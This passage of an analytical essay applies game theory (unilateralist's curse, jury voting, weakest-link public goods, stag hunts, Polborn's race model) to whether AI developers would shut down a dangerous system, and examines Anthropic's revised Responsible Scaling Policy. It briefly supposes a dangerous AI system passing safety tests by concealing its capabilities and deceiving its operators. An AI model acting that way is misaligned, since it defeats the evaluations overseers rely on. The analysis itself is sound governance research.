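With fifteen actors, results that are right 75% of the time and a threshold of 50%, R is about 1.08 and x is about 0.145, so an actor with a favourable result continues about 15% of the time. One actor's stopping is now only weak evidence of danger, since it happens 89% of the time if the system is safe and 96% of the time if it is dangerous. But fourteen actors stopping exactly cancels out one favourable result.

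If the system is dangerous, each actor has a 25% chance of a favourable result and, if it gets one, a 14.5% chance of continuing, or 3.6% overall. The chance that at least one of the fifteen continues is 1 − 0.964^15, or about 43%. If they all followed their own results, that chance would be about 99%. The table gives the same calculation for groups of other sizes.

| Number of actors | Chance of continuing after a favourable result | Dangerous system runs | Safe system is shut down | Dangerous system runs if all follow their own results |
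|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 6% | 44% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% | 58% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| 100 | 2% | 42% | 19% | over 99.9% |

When actors correct for the rule, adding more of them no longer makes a dangerous system more likely to run, but it doesn't improve the group's decision either. As the number of actors grows, the chance that a dangerous system runs settles at about 42%, and the chance that a safe one is shut down rises to about 19%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in juries, where a unanimity rule can make both kinds of mistake likely and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

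A single actor following its own result would make each mistake 25% of the time. Fifteen actors in the mixed equilibrium make one mistake 43% of the time and the other 18%, an average of about 30%, so they would do better to let one actor decide for all. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that giving the actors different roles could plausibly improve the outcome. He also proves that when identical actors can't communicate, the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, so no actor can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

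Armstrong also shows that if the best strategy involves randomising, a single actor can change its probabilities without making the expected outcome worse. In the fifteen-actor case, one actor could do this by continuing after every favourable result, provided that the others kept to 15%. If all fifteen reasoned this way, they would be back at 99%.

These figures also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, an actor would run a system with an even chance of being dangerous, which is very lax if the danger is a catastrophe. If the actors tolerate a risk of only 10%, a test that is right 75% of the time doesn't lower the risk enough, and they shut down every system. With tests that are right 95% of the time, fifteen such actors run a dangerous system about 4% of the time and shut down a safe one about 43% of the time. If each followed its own result, they would run a dangerous system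 54% of the time.

Very bold actors may not change their behaviour. For example, three actors might each accept a 90% chance of danger and have tests that are right 60% of the time. An actor with a favourable result calculates that, even if the other two stop, the chance of safety is 40%. It requires only 10%, so it continues.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

It would be strange for a developer to decide by lottery whether to keep running a dangerous AI system. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, find that the randomising mostly disappears if evidence can take any strength instead of one of two values. Each juror then votes to convict if their evidence of guilt exceeds a cutoff, and is indifferent only if it falls exactly on the cutoff. An AI developer would likewise keep the system running only if its evidence of safety were strong enough, a rule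 much like the thresholds of Bostrom and colleagues.

Duggan and Martinelli's draft concludes that, under unanimity, the chance of a mistake never falls to zero, however large the jury. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe an exception from the published version. If some evidence comes close to proving innocence, a large jury almost always decides correctly, because jurors hold out only when they have such evidence. In a large enough jury, someone will probably have it if the defendant is innocent, and almost nobody will if the defendant is guilty.

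For AI, the exception would require tests that a dangerous system would almost never pass, so that passing could nearly prove a system safe. If a dangerous system could pass the available tests by luck or by concealing what it can do, the chance of a mistake would remain.

Actors with a common aim could avoid the problem by comparing results. Duggan and Martinelli cite work showing that, with two possible results, a single non-binding straw vote is enough to share everything the jurors know. If fifteen actors each ran a test that is right 75% of the time, the pooled results would point the wrong way less than 2% of the time. However, Feddersen says in Chen's 2002 article *Judging the Jury Vote* that a unanimity requirement "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

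### Armstrong's response

In his 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong accepts their theory and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks society often manages the curse without individuals having to reason well. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulfates, but he finds it very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. Countries usually negotiate over such things, which makes them share information and compare estimates.

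He also gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find such problems. Similarly, most entrepreneurs' ideas will probably fail, but society benefits when they try.

Armstrong names three areas where this protection is weak. The first is tail risks, or very unlikely but extremely harmful events. Institutions have little experience of them, and estimates depend heavily on theoretical models, so actors can reach very different conclusions. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. The other two are areas with weak regulation, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and new technologies that regulators have not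 yet caught up with. He places future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, in all three.

His examples rely on someone being able to catch a mistake after it is made. A developer that keeps a dangerous AI system running can't count on that, unless a regulator or another outside body can still stop it. Armstrong concludes that the less past experience helps, the more actors need theory, including an awareness of the curse. AI developers would therefore have to do more of the reasoning themselves.

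### What the correction requires

Actors need to know roughly how many others can run a comparable system. Suppose fifteen actors each believe there are only five. After a favourable result, each continues 43% of the time instead of 15%, and a dangerous system runs about 82% of the time. Developers could easily make this mistake by counting only one another and missing the holders of stolen or published weights.

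They also need to start from roughly similar beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues consider this assumption problematic, while the post replies that the beliefs need not be identical. Both have a point. Suppose one of five actors begins 99% sure that the system is safe and gets a favourable result, while the others begin at 50% and follow their own results. If the other four stop, the first actor should still put the chance of safety at 79%, so it continues. If there are seven actors and the other six stop, it should put the chance at 29%, so it stops too. A large enough group can therefore outweigh a strong prior belief, provided that the optimist trusts the others' tests as much as its own. It should give their results less weight if they all rely on the same test, because four unfavourable results may then be little more evidence than one.

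Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do these calculations in practice, since human reasoning is limited and the value of a real decision can rarely be expressed as one number. The post is more hopeful, citing research in which firms bidding in federal auctions dealt with the winner's curse impressively well. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) also found signs of strategic voting in laboratory juries. But a firm that overbids can bid lower next time, and AI developers may not get that kind of practice.

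People can also go wrong when they combine their own evidence with what others' behaviour implies. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the babies who test positive on one test, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on another, independent test, 20% have it. A baby who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait, because each result alone raises the chance far above 1%. In their surveys, most people used simpler rules, such as averaging the two figures to get 45%.

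Actors can fail to correct for the rule if they average their own evidence with what the others' decisions imply. An actor whose own tests show no danger, but which takes the others' stopping as near-certain proof of danger, would put the risk at about 50%. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if jurors average like this and need to be more than 50% sure of guilt, a large jury acquits almost everyone. Similarly, a large group of AI developers with risk tolerances above 50% would almost never shut down. Developers who would stop at a 5% risk would still stop, so averaging does the most harm among those who are already the least cautious.

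Like shared evidence, this kind of reasoning can correct an actor's estimate of the risk but not its risk tolerance. Suppose all five developers would accept a risk of up to 10%. If four of them stop, each must think the risk is above 10%, which gives the fifth a good reason to doubt its own estimate of 5%. Now suppose the other four would accept at most 2%. Their stopping shows only that they put the risk above 2%, which is consistent with the fifth's estimate, so the fifth has little reason to revise it. The same is true if the fifth believes they stopped because they had less to gain from continuing.

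Gerardi (2000), in *Jury Verdicts and Preference Diversity*, analyses juries whose members are uncertain about one another's preferences. He finds that large juries almost never convict under a unanimity rule, even if the defendant is guilty. If the same holds for AI, a large group of actors who must all agree to a shutdown would almost never shut down a dangerous system. For example, if each actor has a 5% chance of being one that would continue whatever the evidence, a single such actor will keep the system running, however well the others reason. A group of fifteen contains at least one 54% of the time, and a group of a hundred more than 99% of the time.

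## The view that shutdown is a coordination problem actors can solve

Suppose the evidence becomes so clear that all five developers agree about the danger, and each would be better off if they all shut down, even after losing the revenue. They could still fail to do so, because a developer that stops while another carries on loses revenue and gets nothing in return. On this view, the obstacle is the developers' doubt about one another, which is easier to overcome than a real conflict of interest.

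### Why nobody can free-ride

Voluntary contributions usually produce too little of a public good, because people leave the work to others. Hirshleifer found in 1983 that the shortfall is smaller when the lowest contribution sets the amount provided (the weakest-link rule) than when contributions add up (the summation rule), and larger when only the highest contribution counts (the best-shot rule).

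Suppose five people can contribute to a public good, a unit of effort costs 1, and a unit of the good is worth 0.6 to each person. Under the summation rule, one unit of effort gives the group 3 but gives the contributor only 0.6, so nobody contributes. Under the weakest-link rule, producing one more unit of the good takes a unit of effort from all five, so the group would spend 5 to gain 3, and contributing nothing is best for the group too. If the good were worth 2 to each person, the group would spend 5 to gain 10, and each member would spend 1 to gain 2. Under this rule, when the members are alike, any effort that benefits the group also benefits each member, provided the others make it too.

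Brooks explains the same point with the island. An owner who leaves the dyke-building to his neighbour floods them both, so he has nobody to free-ride on. Under the best-shot rule, by contrast, everybody would prefer that somebody else made the one contribution that counts. (In Varian's simpler model, the best-shot and summation rules do equally badly.) Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival can depend on each person doing his duty.

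### The shutdown game

Suppose each actor gains B if all of them shut down, loses c by shutting down whatever the others do, and gets 0 if everyone continues. An actor then gets B − c if all shut down, −c if it shuts down and any other actor continues, and 0 if it continues.

With B = 2 and c = 1, an actor that continues gets 0. An actor that stops gets 1 if the other four also stop and −1 if any of them continues, so it stops only if it expects all four to stop. "All stop" and "all continue" are therefore both Nash equilibria whenever B exceeds c for everyone. An outcome in which only some actors stop is not stable, because each actor that stopped would save c by starting up again.

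B and c come from the gain G, the loss L and the chance of catastrophe p in the earlier formula for risk tolerance. By shutting down, an actor avoids an expected loss of p × L, which is B, and gives up an expected gain of (1 − p) × G, which is c. For the developer whose loss would be 99 times its gain, a 5% risk makes B 4.95 and c 0.95, so it wants a shutdown. The developer close to bankruptcy has the same B but a c of 10.45, so it would continue even if everyone else stopped. B exceeds c exactly when p is above the actor's risk tolerance.

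The shutdown game differs from the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and so has a reason to break any agreement. In the shutdown game, an actor that is sure the others have stopped wants to stop too, so an agreement needs no enforcement if everyone believes the others will keep it. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt* or a trust dilemma. The first name refers to hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

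### Is AI development really a stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a coordination problem they can solve. They start from the assumptions of people who favour racing, namely that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. But a system able to overwhelm a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely. A rival that saw the project coming might also attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

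Their conclusion depends on how large the dangers are compared with the prize. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank mutual restraint above racing alone only after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation would reduce the risks. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Both race if they think losing control would do them little enough harm, and both pause if they think it would do them very great harm. Between these extremes, either each state will pause if the other does, or the leading state pauses while the one behind races. In the second case, the state behind is a holdout, and more trust would not change its choice.

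*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two developers who race for a prize and are each either always safe or always unsafe. The race is a coordination problem, with both safe and both unsafe as equilibria, only if an unsafe developer's chance of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. At 40%, each developer would get 59 if both were safe and about 41 if both were unsafe, but a developer that was unsafe alone would expect about 73. The rivalry for the prize makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Disaster in this game harms only the unsafe developer, whereas a catastrophe from a running AI system would also harm the others.

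### How much doubt the good equilibrium can survive

Now suppose every actor has B above c, but each thinks there is a probability ε that any one of the others will fail to stop, through a technical mistake, a change of leadership or bad faith. If those failures are independent, the chance that all N − 1 others stop is (1 − ε)^(N − 1), and stopping pays only when

(1 − ε)^(N − 1) > c/B.

With c/B at 0.5 and ε at 5%, the left side is 51.3% for 14 actors and 48.8% for 15. A group of 14 would therefore stop, but in a group of 15 stopping is irrational for every actor. The table gives the largest group in which stopping is still rational.

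| c/B | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 45 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 5 | 3 |

The trust each actor needs in the others rises quickly with the number of actors. If c/B is 0.5, each of two actors need only think the other is more likely than not to stop. With five actors, each needs to be 84% sure of each of the others, and with twenty, 96% sure. Greater danger makes coordination easier, because it raises B and lowers c. For the developer whose loss would be 99 times its gain, c/B is 0.19 at a 5% risk of catastrophe and 0.09 at a 10% risk. With ε at 5%, the largest workable group of such developers therefore grows from 33 to 47. Failures with a common cause would also do less harm than the formula implies, because they would tend to happen together.

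An actor for which c exceeds B does more damage than general doubt. It continues even if everyone else stops, so "all stop" is no longer an equilibrium. If each actor has a 10% chance of being of this kind, the chance that none of them is falls from 59% with five actors to 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Once the others know that such an actor exists, they continue too. In the unilateralist's curse, four cautious developers stop and the fifth runs its system alone. In the shutdown game the four have no reason to stop, so one holdout can leave five systems running. (If each extra system adds to the danger, the four still gain something by stopping, and this effect weakens.)

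The mere suspicion that such an actor exists can make coordination fail. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two states that choose whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither arm, but will arm if it expects the other to. There is a small chance that a state wants to arm whatever the other does. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium. In a 2001 draft, they called this a "multiplier effect".

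For example, two AI developers might each know their own c/B but know only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.05. There is a 1 in 21 chance that the other would never stop, so the chance that it stops is at most 95%. A developer whose ratio is above 0.95 will therefore continue. Both can work this out, so the chance that each stops is at most 0.95/1.05, or 91%, and a developer with a ratio above 0.91 continues as well. Each step lowers the limit by about another 5%, until nobody stops, including developers that would lose almost nothing by stopping.

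The chain needs developers at every level of reluctance. If the 20 in 21 who might stop all had ratios below 0.5, a 95% chance that the other developer was one of them would be more than enough, and both could stop. How disagreement is distributed therefore matters as well as how wide it is, and a few firm holdouts may do less harm than a continuous range of half-willing actors. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking beforehand can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero if the chance of facing someone determined to arm is small enough.

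### Shutdown as a matter of effort

After switching off its machines, each developer still has to guard the AI system's weights against theft, watch for unauthorised copies and make sure that no team quietly restarts the system. The shutdown is only as secure as the least careful developer makes it. Varian's model of system reliability fits this case because its actors choose how much effort to make, and the smallest effort determines the chance that the system works.

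Each actor raises its effort until the extra reliability is no longer worth the added cost. The actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the highest reliability the group can reach, and one reluctant actor can pull it well below what the others want. In a simple version, a secure shutdown is worth 1 to everyone and holds with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort. An actor whose effort costs c per unit then wants a reliability of 1 − c. If four developers have a cost of 0.1 and one has a cost of 0.5, the four want 90% but the group gets 50%. The best level for the group as a whole is 82%, because it depends on the average cost, 0.18.

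Adding actors makes this worse only because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually high cost, as in the model of the unilateralist's curse. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, average reliability is 58% with five actors and 52% with twenty, while the best level for the group stays at 75%. But Varian finds that if all actors have the same cost, the best equilibrium is also best for the group, whatever the group's size.

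There are also worse equilibria than the ones in these figures. Every level of effort from zero up to the most reluctant actor's preferred level is an equilibrium, because no actor gains by doing more than the rest.

### When actors don't know one another's costs

*Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) considers actors who each know only their own cost. The paper's example is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy. The enemy will go to the less guarded source. Each country has its own secret intelligence about the threat and its own other uses for the money.

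Extra effort by one actor is wasted if anybody else does less, so each actor multiplies the value of extra effort by the probability that all the others will at least match it. In the best equilibrium, actors with higher costs do less, so for an actor with cost c this probability is H(c), the chance that everybody else has a lower cost. The actor chooses its effort g so that v′(g) × H(c) = c, where v′(g) is the value of a little more of the good. With full information it would choose a larger effort, where v′(g) = c. Every actor except the one with the highest possible cost holds back, because someone else may have a higher cost and do less.

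Barbieri and Malueg work through a case in which an actor with no costs would choose an effort of 1. Costs range from 0 to 1, and the chance that an actor's cost is below c is c^t. The table uses t = 0.2, so the average cost is about 0.17 and 87% of actors have a cost below 0.5. It compares the average outcome when all actors truthfully announce their exact costs with the average outcome in the best equilibrium without communication.

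| Number of actors | Without communication | After announcing exact costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The outcome declines in both columns, but without communication it collapses altogether at six actors, although most of them would find effort cheap.

Communication works only if the messages are precise. If actors can say only that their costs are "favourable" or "unfavourable", the message is uninformative, because everyone wants to be thought favourable so that the others make more effort. If actors announce exact costs and the group adopts the effort level that suits the actor with the highest cost, each actor does best by telling the truth. An actor that understates its cost changes the result only if its true cost is the highest, and then it commits itself to more effort than it wants. If it overstates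 its cost, the group may settle on less effort than it wants. A developer's general statement that it supports a shutdown would be vague in the same way as "favourable". It would be much more useful for the developer to state exactly how strong the evidence of danger must be before it stops.

Barbieri and Malueg assume that after talking, the actors settle on the best equilibrium available, so their result doesn't explain how a distrustful group would get there. The published version, *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods* (2019), also finds that lowering even one actor's costs benefits everyone, which is an argument for paying reluctant actors. It finds too that making actors more alike can leave them worse off. When costs vary widely, many actors have very low costs, and they make more effort because they can expect others to have low costs too.

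### Getting to the better equilibrium

Hirshleifer expected people to choose the best equilibrium because they all prefer it. In *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, Cornes and Hartley (2007) point out that experiments have not supported this, and they add a theoretical objection. The weakest-link rule can be treated as the extreme case of a family of rules in which small contributions matter most but larger ones still count a little. Each of the other rules has a single equilibrium, and as the rules approach the weakest-link rule, that equilibrium usually approaches an outcome worse than the best equilibrium.

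Varian shows that if actors move in turn and the second can see what the first has done, the only equilibrium is the best one. In the shutdown game, the last developer stops if the other four have stopped and its B exceeds its c. The fourth knows this and stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, back to the first. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that laboratory subjects came much closer to the theory when they moved in turn than when they chose at the same time.

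Moving in sequence helps even when some doubt remains. Of the fifteen actors with c/B at 0.5 and ε at 5%, only the first to move has too low a chance that all the others will stop. Once it has stopped, the second depends on only thirteen others, and the 51.3% chance that they all stop is enough. If one actor has a c/B of 0.4 and goes first, the rest have reason to follow.

A developer can also restart if the others don't follow, so a failed attempt may cost it a month's revenue rather than all of c. If failure costs a tenth of c, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 9%, and the largest workable group rises from 14 to 47. A developer that promised to stop once everybody else had stopped would lose nothing if they didn't. But being able to restart easily also makes a successful shutdown less secure, because any member can leave it.

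*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the opposite view. Cooperation in repeated games depends on patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and the paper argues that AI development doesn't meet any of these conditions well enough. This is a serious objection if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint is worthwhile only if the game repeats. In a stag hunt, actors can reach the good equilibrium in a single round, so patience and repetition matter less. They still need to observe one another, because much of ε comes from what they can't see.

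Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about that too. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into a country's economy, and that verification has succeeded in the past under those conditions. Neither condition is likely to hold for a system that businesses already use. Running a finished model also takes less hardware than training one, so each developer would have more reason to doubt that the others had stopped.

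## The view that a cautious developer should not stop alone

Suppose coordination fails and a cautious developer believes that its four rivals will keep their systems running whatever it does. If it stops, the danger remains, it loses its revenue, and it leaves the field to less careful developers. On this view, it should keep its own system running, make it as safe as it can, and press its rivals to make theirs as safe as they can.

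### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

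Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company describes a collective action problem in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, repeats the argument.

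The weakest-link rule implies that one developer's pause can't make the world safe. A pause could make the world less safe only if the cautious developer was doing some good by taking part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build the systems. He says a careful company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and can attract talented people whom its rivals then try to win back by matching its practices. Its AI systems can also help defend against systems that others built carelessly. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and thinks it makes the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

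Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the new version. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The political climate in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

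The company could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy and preferred to rewrite the policy before it reached those levels. They may not have been far away. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

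### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and AI's own contribution to research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

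Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument. That delay lasts until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

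These conditions leave a gap. Suppose five developers, including Anthropic, reach the threshold at about the same time, and four can make a strong argument for safety. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. The fifth developer's carelessness has released Anthropic from having to delay. If all five had adopted the same policy, the careless developer would have released the other four, as a holdout does in the shutdown game.

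Doubt about even one competitor can have the same effect, because Anthropic requires strong evidence about all of them. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 90% chance of supplying that evidence, the chance that all four do is 66%. With nine competitors, it is 39%.

The promise that applies when Anthropic leads would be hard to trigger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US regulators it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. But the promise also requires clear evidence that nobody else is close. Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic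 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story about the company's voluntary six-week delay.

As that delay shows, Anthropic can still pause when it isn't obliged to, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases its promises don't cover. This is less useful to rivals than a promise. A developer deciding whether to stop needs to know what the others will do, and a company that keeps all its options open tells it very little.

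This argument concerns training and releasing new models, and parts of it do not apply well to switching off a system that is already running. A developer that switches off one dangerous system keeps its staff, its older models and most of its research, so it need not lose its place among the leaders, and it can restart. However, its customers can move to a rival's system the same day. A pause in training guards against a system that nobody has built yet, whereas evidence strong enough to prompt a shutdown would probably concern a system that could do harm now. If a developer found that its own system had been deceiving its operators, the carelessness of its rivals would not make that system any safer.

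### A race in which nobody gains by holding back

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, formalizes the argument against stopping alone. Each of N players develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses a level x. A higher x means fewer restrictions and a stronger technology, but if x is above a critical level that nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a catastrophe for all the players. F(x) is the chance that x is above that level.

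If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α determines how much a technological advantage raises a player's chance of winning. A player whose technology is 10% stronger than its only rival's wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

A catastrophe gives every player −1, losing the contest gives 0, and winning gives π_i, which differs between players. Player i's expected payoff is therefore

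[1 − F(x_max)] × (chance of winning) × π_i − F(x_max),

where x_max is the highest level that anyone chooses. A player with a higher π accepts more danger for the same chance of winning, so π works much like risk tolerance. Polborn's example of a π of zero is the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, after he heard that an atomic explosion might ignite the oceans. Compton's first reaction was that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending humanity. He later decided to go ahead unless the chance was more than about three in a million.

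If one player is more careful than the rest, it can loosen its restrictions as far as x_max and win more often without making a catastrophe more likely, because the danger depends only on x_max. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level, however much their attitudes differ. By the same reasoning, a cautious AI developer's restraint lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

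The most reckless player, the one with the highest π, alone determines which levels are possible, because it has the most to gain by going beyond any shared level. If it is content to stay there, everyone is. Polborn finds that if α is high enough, this player always wants to go further, and all players go to the maximum even if they value the prize far less than they fear the catastrophe. Whatever α is, everyone going to the maximum is an equilibrium, since a player who holds back alone achieves nothing.

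The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium when each player's gain from winning is a tenth of their loss from a catastrophe. The figures are based on the assumptions that the danger rises in proportion to x and that players can go well beyond the levels they settle on.

| Number of players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
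| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 31% |

Polborn also gives a shorter formula,

1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × (1 + π/N) / (απ)),

which matches the table for two players but gives lower figures for large groups, because it only checks whether a player would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly. For ten players with α at 30 it gives 21%. At that level, though, a player that loosened its restrictions by a tenth would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66% and come out ahead, so the others would have to respond. The table uses Polborn's full condition, which rules out large jumps as well.

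The race is most dangerous with two players, and each additional player makes it safer. With two players and α at 3, a player that loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 50.75%. With ten players, the same step raises it only from 10% to 10.27%. A player's own loss in a catastrophe doesn't depend on the number of players, so in a larger group it risks as much for a smaller gain.

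This contradicts the model of the unilateralist's curse, in which each additional actor adds another chance of a large mistake. Polborn's players all know F, so adding players changes only how much each gains by pulling ahead.

His result also holds the boldest player's π fixed. With α at 3, adding a third player to two whose π is 0.1 makes the race more dangerous if the third player's π is above about 0.11. If one of five players raises its π from 0.1 to 0.5 while the other four stay the same, the chance of catastrophe rises from 4.7% to 18%. A larger group is more likely to include someone unusually bold, which in a real industry would work against the benefit of larger numbers. To cancel that benefit, the boldest of twenty players would have to value the prize about twice as much as the boldest of five. That is easily possible if attitudes to risk vary widely, but not if the developers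 are much alike.

The model partly supports the case against stopping alone. If one of five equally bold players left the race for good, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 4.7% to 5.3%, because the remaining four would each gain more by pulling ahead. But if one of two players left, the other would have nobody to beat and would choose a safe level. A developer with a single serious rival therefore can't use the model to justify staying, if it can leave for good and the rival knows it.

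### Whether the others would follow

The argument assumes that a stop would not change what other developers do, but Anthropic has repeatedly claimed that its example influences its rivals. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, that some companies copied its filters against biological weapons, and that the principles behind such frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

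Amodei argues that a company at the frontier has far more power to pull the others upwards. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic for, among other things, abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in his blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company that stopped would lose that advantage. But Amodei concedes in a footnote to his essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so falling behind would reduce Anthropic's influence without ending it.

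A better reason to doubt that rivals would follow is that a stop costs a developer its revenue, whereas a safety framework or a filter costs fairly little. Amodei's own examples suggest that rivals respond differently when caution is expensive. Anthropic's filters block so much legitimate biology that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Those competitors would probably welcome the customers of a developer that shut down.

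Even so, the chance that others follow doesn't need to be high to justify stopping. In the earlier example of the shutdown game, about 9% was enough for a developer that could restart with little loss. The argument therefore rules out a temporary stop only if the developer is nearly certain that others won't follow. A stop might also persuade people who aren't convinced by test results. Anthropic found that ambiguous results made a weak case for joint action, and outsiders have more reason to believe a company's warnings if it switches off a profitable system than if it keeps the system running.

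### How much danger the careful developer adds

In the earlier illustration of five systems with independent 2% risks, one developer that stops lowers the total from 9.6% to 7.8%. Stopping would leave the world no safer if it made the other four systems each about a quarter more dangerous, raising their risks from 2% to 2.5%. If the cautious developer's system was only half as dangerous as the others, an increase from 2% to about 2.25% would cancel the benefit. A careful developer could conceivably have that much influence on its rivals, but this needs evidence. If all the systems share one flaw, stopping alone removes almost no danger, so even a small loss of influence would make stopping a mistake.

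A leading developer also affects how fast the others work. Amodei acknowledges this tension in his strategy, since being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects more bluntly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, Anthropic draws other companies into both races. He also thinks the "top" it has in mind is still far from adequate.

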